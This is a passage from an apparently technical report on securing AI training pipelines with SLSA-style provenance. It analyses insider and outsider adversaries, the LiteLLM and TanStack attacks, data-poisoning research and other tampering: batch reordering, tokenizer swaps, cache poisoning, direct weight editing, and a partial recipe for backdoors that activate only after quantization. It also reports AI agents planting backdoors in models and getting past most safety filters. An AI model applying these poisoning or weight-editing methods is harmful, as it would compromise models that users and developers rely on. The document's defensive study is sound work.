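| Restarts and manual changes | Control plane | Platform administrators, and anyone who finds another way into the job |
| Files the job opened | Storage layer | Storage administrators |
| Checkpoint digests | Control plane, by hashing the stored files | Platform administrators |
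| Contents of each batch, training error | Training script | Anyone who can alter the job |

Unfortunately, however the work is divided, the training job itself has to write the last row, which connects the data to the weights. Trusted hardware can at least show which program wrote it.

SLSA recommends that build platforms document which fields the tenant supplies and the control plane does not check. A training platform could do the same for each type of log entry. If a platform has modes that differ in security, SLSA also requires a separate identifier for each mode and recommends separate signing identities. A training service that offers both locked and interactive runs should therefore sign them with different keys, so a verifier can accept one kind and refuse the other.

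### Could an interactive run meet Build L3?

Engineers often use SSH, which opens a command line on a remote machine, to inspect a running job. SLSA's threat model includes a project owner who uses SSH to alter a build in progress. At Build L3, the provenance must list this access and what the owner did with it among the *external parameters*, the inputs that people outside the platform control. These parameters won't match the values the verifier expects, so she rejects the build.

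The threat model treats the platform's on-call engineers differently. If one of them alters a build over SSH, the provenance may not record it, so the verifier has to decide beforehand whether the platform has adequate controls, such as two-person approval and audit logs.

As the rules are worded, an interactive training run could meet L3. The platform may allow remote influence if "all such interactions are captured as externalParameters", and the isolation rules don't require a build to be short or unattended. Capturing every interaction is the hard part. If an engineer uploads a script and runs it, the record must include the script's digest as well as the command. If she changes weights in memory with a debugger, it must include the new values. SLSA counts all the machines in a distributed build as one build environment, so the record must cover every node of the cluster.

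A complete record would still be hard to use. SLSA warns that a list of commands is "likely impractical to verify" because the commands change with every build. It recommends keeping them in a source repository and listing only the repository as a parameter. An engineer who wants a lower learning rate at step 612,000 could commit a new settings file, have a colleague approve it, and let the control plane apply it between steps. The external parameters would then be the repository and a short list of approved changes, each with its step number. SLSA also lets a verifier accept any value within a range known to be safe, which would suit small changes to the learning rate.

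So an interactive run could plausibly reach L3 if engineers make all their changes in this structured way. If they have an unrestricted command line, the platform might meet the literal requirements of L3 and still produce provenance that no verifier could sensibly accept.

Even a legitimate L3 label would leave large gaps, because SLSA's authors had software builds in mind:

- **Dependencies.** Because the list of files a build fetches is only "best effort", a training job could download an extra dataset that A2 doesn't list, and the platform would still meet L3. A missing library is a nuisance in software provenance, but here the missing item could be the poisoned data.
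- **Earlier stages.** If every restart counts as a new build, a job that resumes at step 990,000 gets an L3 attestation for the last 1% of the run. A level doesn't extend to a build's inputs, so the checkpoint it started from could have any history. Beam's pretraining, with its 103 interruptions, would need 104 linked attestations.
- **The output digest.** SLSA considers it harmless that a job may report its own output digest, because a malicious build would come from the wrong repository and the verifier would reject it for that reason. A member of the training team can start a job from the right repository, alter it while it runs, and report the digest of a checkpoint trained elsewhere.

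The platform can close part of the last gap by hashing the checkpoint itself. That proves the file came out of the job, but not that the job trained it, because, as SLSA points out, a build can copy a file from its input to its output.

A borderline case is a training program that checks a web address every 100 steps for new settings, where an engineer edits the file at that address. The program fetches the file itself, so the file looks like an ordinary dependency, which the provenance may omit. But SLSA also defines complete external parameters to mean that outsiders have no other way to influence the build. A strict assessor would probably fail this platform, though a lenient one might pass it, so a verifier who relies on an L3 certificate for training should ask how the assessor treated such files.

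### Three adversaries

The attacks a hybrid pipeline can stop depend on the attacker's position. The cases below assume that a separate control plane writes as much of the log as it can, and that the promotion gate hashes files immediately before their next use.

An *outsider with write access to storage* can overwrite shards, checkpoints and models but has no signing keys. The hybrid works best against this attacker, because a changed file no longer matches its signed digest. The outsider can still succeed by acting before anyone computes the digest, for example by altering raw documents before the snapshot. The outsider can also replace an unsigned checkpoint before a restart.

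A *member of the training team* can change the training code and the running job but cannot sign the packing or conversion attestations. An approved change to the run leaves a record, but a team member who alters the script can make it train on extra data while logging only the declared shard, as in the attack described earlier. The team member can also openly propose a poisoned dataset and send it through the hermetic stages, which will process it exactly as declared. The highest level of SLSA's source-code track requires two trusted people to review every change, but the specification has no remedy for two colleagues who collude or a reviewer who approves without looking.

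According to SLSA, an *administrator of the platform* can run any code on it, alter network traffic, use the signing keys and enter running builds. They can therefore sign false statements about any stage. An independent rebuild would expose a false A1 or A3, but nobody can check A2 that way. Log hashes held by an outside party expose later edits to the log, but not entries that were false from the start.

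*The lab itself* can do all this and also decides what outsiders see. It could train on undeclared data and publish a log that lists only the declared data. The log could even include the real training errors, which would look natural. L3 doesn't even cover a malicious insider at the build platform. SLSA suggests asking the platform's operator questions such as how many employees have privileged access and what would stop them from abusing it. A verifier who doubts the lab needs to get the answers from someone else.

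| Adversary | The hybrid prevents | The hybrid detects | The hybrid misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with write access to storage | Use of altered shards, checkpoints or models that have a signed digest | Edited or deleted log entries | Documents altered before the snapshot; a replaced checkpoint that nobody had signed |
| Member of the training team | Forged attestations for the outer stages | Manual changes made through the control plane; undeclared reads from central storage | False entries from the training script; data that reached the job by another route; poisoned data that a reviewer approved |
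| Platform administrator or the lab | Almost nothing | False packing or conversion attestations, if an independent party rebuilds; log entries rewritten after their hash went to an outside party | A log that was false when written; undeclared training data; a checkpoint from a different run |

"Detects" means that the evidence exists, but someone still has to look at it. If the training script writes the whole log, the result in the second row is worse, because a team member can also leave manual changes out of the log.

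### Valid provenance from a compromised pipeline

Cesarano and Monperrus recommend splitting the pipeline, but they also argue that SLSA and in-toto attestations do not solve the problem of verifying trained models, because the verifier must now trust whoever signs for the file instead of the file itself. An attacker who controls the signer, or the training environment the signer vouches for, can get valid provenance for a poisoned run.

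Their example is the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. They describe it as a case in which a compromised pipeline put malicious code into its output while emitting valid signatures, but the other published accounts suggest otherwise.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline ran. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the pipeline automatically downloaded the newest version of Trivy, which attackers had replaced with a malicious release. The malicious scanner ran inside the pipeline and stole its credentials. On March 24, 2026, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish two backdoored versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these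 versions. It puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes.

LiteLLM reports that, based on initial evidence, the attacker bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. If so, the attacker stole publishing access, and the pipeline never built or attested to the malicious files. Provenance would have been useful here because, as PyPI notes, attestations let users see when a release didn't come from the usual workflow. LiteLLM has since adopted the publishing method that supports them.

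If LiteLLM's build had been hermetic, it would have run a pinned version of the scanner, and without network access even a malicious scanner could not have sent the credentials anywhere. A logged training run has neither protection unless the developer adds it separately.

The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, is a better example of valid provenance from a compromised pipeline. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, by Rapid7's account. SLSA (2026) describes how they did it:

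1. The attackers proposed a change to the project from their own copy of the code. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the trusted repository's privileges.
2. Their code put malicious files into a cache that the project's release workflow also used.
3. The release workflow loaded those files. They read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

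The signatures were valid, and the attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. Nobody had modified the workflow itself. A verifier who checked for the expected builder would have accepted every package.

SLSA puts the platform at L2, although some reports said the packages had L3 attestations. A platform that met L3's rules on shared caches and signing keys would have blocked this attack. For a training platform, the equivalent precaution is to keep the key that signs A2 off the training machines. If the training script can read the key, anyone who takes over the script can sign as the platform.

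The case also shows that outsiders can gain insider access during an attack. These attackers began without even write access to storage, and by the last step they were running code inside the release job with the same powers as a team member.

Defenders of attestation can accept that it only relocates trust and still argue that relocation helps. One of SLSA's guiding principles is to trust a small number of platforms and verify everything they produce, because experts can examine a few platforms closely but not thousands of developers. Moving from L2 to L3 lets a verifier trust the platform instead of each developer who can influence the build. On GitHub, for example, developers reach L3 by using a shared workflow that they can't edit. The "trust root moves rather than disappears", in SLSA's words, and here it moves to whoever controls that workflow.

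Independent rebuilding is a good defence for the data and evaluation stages because it can reveal false records from the build platform. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would have produced different files and exposed the poisoned cache. Nobody can rebuild an ordinary training run this way, so a verifier has no independent check on the platform that everyone relies on.

### Is the remainder small and bounded?

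Cesarano and Monperrus answer their own objection with the claim that what remains unverified is small and bounded. To test this, suppose independent parties have rebuilt both neighbours of the training run. Let $T$ be the tokens, $D$ the packed data, $C$ the checkpoint and $M$ the converted model. The rebuilds prove

$$D = \text{pack}(T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M = \text{convert}(C).$$

Neither equation connects $C$ to $D$. An attacker who controls the training platform can substitute any checkpoint $C'$ of the right shape, have the hermetic stage convert it, and get a chain that looks just as good. The outer stages leave only one of the four links uncovered, but their only check on the substituted weights is the evaluation scores.

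There is also a lot of software inside the boundary. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects pulls in 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. That set covers serving and data preparation as well, so a training job loads only part of it. But the LiteLLM attackers needed only one compromised tool, and every package the job loads can alter the weights, as well as the log if the script writes it.

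The number of people who could have made A2 false is easier to bound. If a separate control plane starts the job and handles every change, the developer can list them: the platform's administrators, the people who can alter the training code, and anyone who can get into the running job. Without the hybrid, the list would also include everyone who can write to the data or model storage. A shorter list helps security staff who have to monitor these people or investigate them after an incident. It helps an outsider who distrusts the whole lab less, since everyone on the list works there.

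Recovering from an attack is harder for a model than for ordinary software. After its compromise, LiteLLM checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by comparing the published files with their source code. A developer who learns that someone broke into a training job has no source code to compare the checkpoint with, and has to rely on the log.

If the control plane recorded the break-in at step 400,000, and an outside party already held the digest of the checkpoint from that step, the developer can go back to that checkpoint and repeat the remaining 600,000 steps. If the log doesn't show when the attacker got in, the only safe course is to start again from step 0.

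## Tampering between data preparation and training

In the reference design, the packing job writes 10,000 shards, the control plane signs manifest 7c1e, and the training job reads the shards over roughly the next 60 days. Before the manifest is signed, a poisoned cache or an unapproved tokenizer can put the wrong tokens into the shards. Afterward, an attacker can overwrite shards in storage, change the order in which the job reads them, or load extra data. The less an attacker needs to change, the stricter the checks must be.

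### How little poison is enough

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to plant a simple backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

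The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Souly and colleagues count it as a success if the trigger raises the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and the rise exceeded 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but 250 documents were still enough. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. With a Llama model of 8 billion weights, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

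These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for any backdoor in any model. The reference design has about 63 times as much data as the largest of these runs. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script that the attacker controls. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean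 ones on ordinary benchmarks.

But 0.1% of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run with noisy results. Training a model to take a harmful action, in a way that survives post-training, therefore seems to require much more poison than training it to output gibberish. Still, a cautious developer should plan for small changes to the data, because attackers can improve their poison. When Hu and colleagues changed only how the poisoned documents presented the backdoor, the attack's success rate on a model with 4 billion weights rose from 3.2% to 92.7%.

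The attack's success also depends on when the model sees the poison. In further experiments on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them arrived in the same batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. Further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also reports that sensitivity to poison changes during training. An attacker who puts a few hundred sequences into one batch, as in the earlier example at step 700,000, may therefore achieve less than one who spreads them across several.

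### Files changed after signing

Suppose an attacker with write access to storage changes 250 of the 1 billion sequences after the control plane has signed the manifest. Each shard with a changed sequence now has a different digest, so fresh hashes of all 10,000 shards will expose the attack. A defender who checks only a sample may miss it. If the defender checks a random fraction $f$ of the items and the attacker has changed $m$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

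$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m.$$

The items can be single sequences, if the developer has kept a digest for each, or whole shards.

| Check | The attacker's changes | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million random sequences | 250 sequences | 22% |
| 12 million random sequences | 250 sequences | 95% |
| 100 random shards | 250 sequences in 250 different shards | 92% |
| 100 random shards | 250 sequences in one shard | 1% |
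| All 10,000 shards | Any | 100% |

The attacker may need fewer than 250 sequences. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and a sequence in the reference design holds 16,384, so all 250 documents would fit into 26 sequences. A check of 1 million sequences would have less than a 3% chance of finding any of the 26. Packing the documents so tightly might weaken the attack, though, because fewer training steps would include poison.

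There is little reason to hash only a sample of the shards. At 2 GB per second, twice the speed assumed earlier, one core hashes all 66 TB in about nine hours. *Sentry* reports that hashing an 8.6 GB model on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that slower rate, the shards would need about 55 core-hours, which is very little compared with a 60-day training run.

The gate also has to check that it has the right manifest. SLSA describes an attacker who swaps a package and its certificate for another package with its own valid certificate. In a training pipeline, the attacker could restore an older set of shards along with its signed manifest, perhaps from before the developer removed some poisoned documents. All the digests would match. The gate must therefore be configured in advance to accept only manifest 7c1e for this run and reject any other, even one with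 a valid signature.

A manifest also has to identify files by their contents rather than their locations. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Anyone who later gains control of an address can change the image at that address. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way for about $60. Digests of the images, recorded when the list was made, would expose the replacements.

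### Signing every stage

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, considers an attacker who can write to any unsigned stage of a pipeline, including the files with the training labels. The experiment used about 9,600 sound recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. A small neural network learned to sort the recordings into six classes. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. On average over three runs, the resulting model mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

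Overall accuracy is a poor test for tampering because it barely drops when a model fails on a rare class. If a class makes up a fraction $\beta$ of the test set, misclassifying every example in it lowers accuracy by at most $\beta$. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal the relabelling, but not a backdoor that stays inactive on normal inputs.

The numbers in this paper need some caution. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was small only relative to the whole dataset. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should also have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless the clean model already got most of them wrong. In another test, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, but the paper's figures put only about 182 in the training set. The argument about rare classes still holds, but the 95.7% figure is weak evidence about other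 models.

Dahme proposes that each stage sign its output before the next stage reads it. After preparing the recordings, the developer combines the identifier, label and file hashes of every recording into one digest and signs it. The training program recomputes the digest before loading any data and stops if it differs. This catches any label changed after signing. But Dahme also lists a compromised annotation company as a possible attacker, and its false labels would already be in the dataset when the developer signs it.

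### Files changed between the check and the read

An attacker can replace a shard after the promotion gate checks it and before the job reads it. In a 60-day run, this gap can last for weeks, since the job doesn't reach shard 9,000 until about day 54. The gap also exists if the gate checks the central copy and the job reads copies on local disks.

Storage that refuses to overwrite files helps, although its administrators may be able to get around it. A stronger defence is to check the data again as the job loads it. With one digest per shard, the loader has to read 6.6 GB before it can verify the first sequence. A *Merkle tree*, the structure Dahme uses, makes smaller checks possible. The developer hashes each sequence $x_i$, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one digest remains:

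$$\ell_i = H(x_i), \qquad \text{parent} = H(\text{left} \,\|\, \text{right}).$$

The last digest, called the root, commits the developer to every sequence and to their order. To prove that a sequence belongs to the dataset, someone supplies the neighbouring digest at each level. The verifier hashes upwards from the sequence and compares the result with the signed root. A billion sequences need 30 levels, so the proof for a 66 KB sequence is 30 digests long, or less than 1 KB. A plain list of a billion digests would take 32 GB.

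Checking data at load time adds almost no work. Each training step reads 1,000 sequences, or 66 MB, which one core can hash in about 0.03 seconds, while the step itself takes about 5 seconds in a 60-day run. The loader must hash the same bytes in memory that it passes to the model, because if it hashed a file and then reopened it, the file could be changed in between. After a crash, the loader must repeat the check for any data it reads again.

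The system in *Sentry* moves the check to the GPU, so that it covers data that never passes through the CPU. For datasets, it uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the digests of the individual items:

$$D = \sum_i h(x_i) \bmod q.$$

Here $h$ gives each item a digest of several numbers, and the sum adds the digests position by position. The GPU updates the total as each batch arrives and keeps a separate total for each data provider. In tests with 50,000 images and 40,000 short texts, hashing and signature checks took 13% of the data pipeline's time for images and 5% for text. With hashing on the CPU, the shares were 41% and 76%.

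A sum is the same in any order, so the training job can shuffle the data freely, but the check can't detect a malicious reordering. The check also compares the total with the signed digest only after the last batch, so in the reference design, the developer wouldn't learn of a change made on day 3 until day 60. If each shard had its own signed total, the job could compare totals every 100 steps, or about every nine minutes.

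*Sentry* also assumes that the user who runs the check is honest. That is reasonable for someone who downloads a dataset from a public site, but less so inside a large company. The paper cites a case in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged the company's models. If the check is part of the training script, anyone who can edit the script can remove it.

### A poisoned cache of tokenized shards

Tokenizing a large corpus takes time, so a developer may cache the finished token files and reuse them. Later jobs find each file by its key. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* page describes how an attacker can poison a similar cache in ordinary software builds. If the key contains only the digest of a source file, the attacker can compile that file with a setting that disables its access check, and the cache stores the result. Later builds from the same source file look up the same key and receive the attacker's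 version.

The equivalent mistake in a training pipeline would be to identify token files only by the digest of the original text. Someone could process the text with a modified tokenizer, and the packing job would later pick up those tokens. SLSA recommends a key that covers everything that affects the output. For token files, that would be

$$K = H\big(H(\text{text}) \,\|\, H(\text{tokenizer}) \,\|\, H(\text{program}) \,\|\, H(\text{settings})\big).$$

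A complete key identifies the inputs but cannot be used to check the stored output, so an attacker who knows the key and can write to the cache directly can store any file under it. SLSA therefore also requires that only the control plane can write to the cache, or that each entry has its own L3 provenance.

Hashing at later stages does not protect against this. Attestation A1 lists tokens 5b20 as its input, but 5b20 would be the digest of the poisoned files. The packing job would process them correctly, and every later digest would match. An independent rebuild from the original text would expose the problem, but only if it runs without the shared cache.

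The TanStack attack also used a poisoned cache. According to SLSA, both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", and an alert for releases from failed runs could have caught them within minutes. A packing job could similarly refuse token files that it can't match to a successful tokenization job.

### A tokenizer that differs from the attested one

A developer might approve one tokenizer and run another, by accident or because someone replaced it. Recording the vocabulary does not rule this out. Most large language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered *merge list*. If the vocabulary contains a, b, c, ab and bc, the text "abc" becomes ab and c when the merge list joins a and b first, but a and bc when it joins b and c first. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) shows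 how three algorithms can split the word "quantize" with one vocabulary.

Accidental differences of this kind need not do much harm, and the paper even proposes running trained models without their merge lists. A deliberate change could be worse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a tokenizer can change the form in which a model receives dangerous strings. A cruder change would swap the numbers the tokenizer assigns to two words, such as "allow" and "deny", so that the model learns from text in which each word replaces the other.

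The tokenization attestation should list digests of the vocabulary, the merge list, the text-cleaning rules, and the program that applies them. The promotion gate can compare these with the approved tokenizer's digests. A verifier can also check the output by tokenizing the original documents again and comparing the token IDs.

Converting the tokens back into text is a weaker test. It would reveal the swapped words but miss the change to "abc", because both tokenizations produce the same text.

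### Altered order and mixing weights

An attacker can also influence a model without changing any of its training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained small models and changed only the order of the data or which items were batched together. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of adjusting weights batch by batch.

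The reason this works is visible in the formula for a series of SGD steps. Let $\theta_1$ be the starting weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L_j$ the error on batch $j$. After $N$ batches, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1).$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum depends on which batches came earlier, and the attacker can exploit that dependence.

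The attacker in these experiments ranked the data by the size of the model's errors. When the attacker couldn't see the model, they trained a smaller substitute alongside it and ranked the data by the substitute's errors. The table gives test accuracy for two image datasets and one set of news articles, with ranges for the four orderings in the study.

| Dataset | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Items moved between batches |
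|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 91% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 76% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News (text) | 91% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor in an image classifier by choosing ordinary training images that pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned images would have. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, although results varied widely between runs. With visibly altered images, it worked 99% of the time.

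It isn't clear how far these results carry over to large language models. Reordering whole batches had no effect on the news classifier. The attacker also used the first pass through the data to collect it and manipulated the order only in later passes, but the run in the reference design has no later passes because it reads each sequence once. The attacker must also respond to the model while it trains. Shumailov and colleagues list several places where malicious code could do this, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the software that fetches data in advance.

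Fixing the order of the data largely removes the opportunity to tamper with it between preparation and training. If the developer compiles the data in training order, as Reflection did for Beam, a loader that checks each sequence's position against the Merkle root will detect any change.

The developer itself might still choose a convenient order before signing. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose deriving the random seed from the data:

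$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_a$ are the data items and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. A public program turns $s$ into the order of the data and the starting weights. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order, so the developer can't design documents to suit a particular moment in training. The developer can try different values of $r$ and keep a favourite, but has no direct control over the result.

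Packing determines the data order in the reference design, so the seed would have to come from the token files with digest 5b20. An auditor can also recompute Open-1B's data order from its seed and corpus files, but Donaghy and colleagues let the developer choose the seed freely, unlike Choi and colleagues.

Mixing weights need a separate check because a perfectly random shuffle can still draw too much from one source. If a small source contains 50 poisoned documents, reading it five times instead of once would show the model poisoned text 250 times, although repeats may work less well than new documents. A verifier can catch this by comparing each source's token count with the approved settings (d3c7).

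### Extra data loaded mid-run

None of the checks on shards can detect data that isn't in the manifest. Even if all 10,000 shards are intact and in the right order, the training job can also read other data.

Choi and colleagues looked for traces of such data in the model's checkpoints. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. A model does unusually well on text it was just trained on, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint was recently trained on the data that the developer declared. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The test helps spot declared data that the developer secretly left out, but it doesn't reveal extra data, since the verifier doesn't know which documents to test for.

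When Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of the data between two checkpoints, or 50% more web text, the weights also moved noticeably further than usual, and retraining that part of the run confirmed the difference. But 5% of the data in that interval is about 25 million tokens, almost 60 times as much as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition in a few places and can't detect an inserted backdoor.

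It is easier to stop extra data from getting in, or to catch the job reading it. The developer can cut off the job's network access except to the approved store, and the loader can refuse any file that the manifest doesn't list. A loader that reads every file in a folder would accept an unsigned 10,001st shard. To catch the job reading extra data, the record has to show which files the job opened. Measuring how much data it reads won't help, since 250 extra sequences come to only 16 MB out of 66 TB, and a single restart would cause a larger difference.

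That read log has to come from a system the training team can't edit, such as the storage layer. Even an accurate log can miss data that arrives by another route. At 4 bytes per token, 250 poisoned documents take up 1.7 MB, and an attacker could hide them in the container image that holds the training code. Opening that image is a normal part of the job, so someone also has to review its contents before the run.

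### Data poisoned before signing

An outsider can avoid all these checks by poisoning the raw text before the developer takes its snapshot. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a public web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and describes posting on that many as feasible with automated commenting.

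Filters may remove some of the poison, but they would have to catch nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues found that their most effective poison was also the hardest to recognise, because it looked like ordinary technical writing. They recommend choosing more trustworthy sources and, since no filter is perfect, checking an agent's commands before they run. If a poisoned page gets past the filters, the hermetic stages will tokenize and pack it like any other page, and every digest will still match.

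## Tampering between training and model conversion

The training run in the reference design leaves 100 checkpoints in storage. The developer chooses the last one, and attestation A2 records its digest, a613. The conversion job can check that its input file matches this digest, but not that training produced the file. If someone swaps or edits the file before the digest is computed, the records from the rest of the pipeline will show nothing wrong. An attacker can also prepare weights that become harmful only when an honest converter processes them, or change only the files that ship with the weights.

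### From a hundred checkpoints to one package

Developers often merge several checkpoints or choose among them by evaluation scores, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Developers then change the file format, quantize the weights and often compile the model into code for a particular chip. The finished package also contains the tokenizer and a *prompt template*, a text pattern that marks which parts of the input come from the user and which from the developer or the model.

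| Step | Does a rerun give the same bits? | What the developer has to pin |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes, if a fixed rule picks the winner | The candidates' digests, their scores and the rule |
| Averaging or merging | Yes, with a fixed order of addition | Every checkpoint, its share and the number format |
| Format conversion | Usually, once timestamps are gone | Converter and library versions |
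| Quantization by rounding alone | Usually | Library version and settings |
| Quantization with calibration data | Not always, because the model has to run, usually on a GPU | Calibration text and its order, seed, library versions, GPU type |
| Compilation | Often not, if the compiler times several routines and keeps the fastest | Compiler version and options, driver, target chip |
| Packaging | Yes | Tokenizer, template, configuration files, wrapper scripts |

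Some quantization methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see where rounding does the most damage. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, offers both "k-quants", which use only the model's weights, and "i-quants", which also need calibration data (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*, 2025).

An insider can misuse checkpoint selection without forging anything. A team member who wants a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests can pick whichever untampered checkpoint refuses the fewest. The developer can make this harder by setting the selection rule before scoring the checkpoints and logging every candidate's score.

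Merging gives an attacker more places to interfere. The average of $k$ checkpoints is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i,$$

so someone who can edit only one of them can still shift the average by any amount $\Delta$, by adding $k\Delta$ to that one. The promotion gate therefore has to check the history of every checkpoint in the merge.

### Editing finished weights

Most earlier backdoor attacks on models that read images needed poisoned examples and further training. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit the weights directly. The agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, could inspect a model's weights, change them and test the result, but could not train the model or compute gradients. They targeted five open models with up to 4.3 billion weights, three that screen images for unsafe content and two that read text in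 images.

After the edits, a barely visible pattern made the screening models call an unsafe image safe in 93–100% of cases and made the text readers output a string of the attacker's choice in 78–100%. Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02. The agents altered between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights, and each attack cost less than $30. Successful runs on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

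Nobody has shown that this works as well on a frontier model, but it means that an attacker who can write to checkpoint storage for a few hours may not need any control over the training job.

Dabholkar and colleagues also asked an agent to audit the models by reading their weights, without running them or seeing a clean copy. The agent flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones. Typical signs were unusually large values in a few layers and weights that pointed towards output words such as "Safe". The check is promising, but it was tested on only seven edited models, and the editing agents' goals did not include hiding from an audit. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that some edited weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, so an audit that finds nothing can't prove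 that a checkpoint is clean.

### Why a forged digest matters more in training

SLSA says of a forged output digest that "this is not a problem". In its example, the real MyPackage has digest abcdef and is built from the repository good/my-package. A build from evil/my-package can produce an attestation that lists abcdef as its output, or even copy the real file to its output, but a verifier will reject the attestation because it lists the wrong repository.

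According to a footnote, copying requires the file itself. An attacker who knows only the digest would have to break the hash function to build a matching file, but SLSA identifies no known harm from that case either.

The argument holds when a good file is attributed to a bad repository. In a training pipeline, the danger is that a bad file, such as an edited checkpoint, is attributed to a good repository. In ordinary software, the build steps that report the digest come from the approved repository, and L3 requires a record of any outside interference with them. If an attacker gets past that defence and the build is reproducible, anyone with the source code can still detect the tampering by rebuilding the package and getting a different file.

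An ordinary training run often weakens the first defence, because engineers change jobs while they are running. It also lacks the second, so a verifier has no independent value to compare with a613.

An attacker can also exploit copying, because training jobs routinely resume from existing checkpoints. A team member could plant an edited checkpoint labelled step 999,999, start an approved job that resumes from it, and let the job train for one step. The platform's attestation for that job would still be true, because the platform would have run unmodified code and hashed the output itself. To catch this, a verifier has to require linked attestations back to step 0.

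SLSA's conclusion therefore holds for the conversion job, because a verifier can repeat the conversion, so it doesn't matter who computed digest 4dd9. It does not hold for the training job, where the control plane has to compute the digest and the record of restarts has to be complete.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Quantization can activate harmful behaviour that the full-precision model doesn't show. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this before large language models were common. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) described a language model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after 8-bit quantization.

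The attack works because rounding sends many different weights to the same value. If a quantizer rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use that freedom in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model until it misbehaves. Call its weights $w$.
2. For each weight $w_i$, find the interval $I_i$ of values that round to the same number.
3. Train the good behaviour back in while keeping every weight inside its interval:

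$$\min_v \; L_{\text{good}}(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i \in I_i \text{ for all } i,$$

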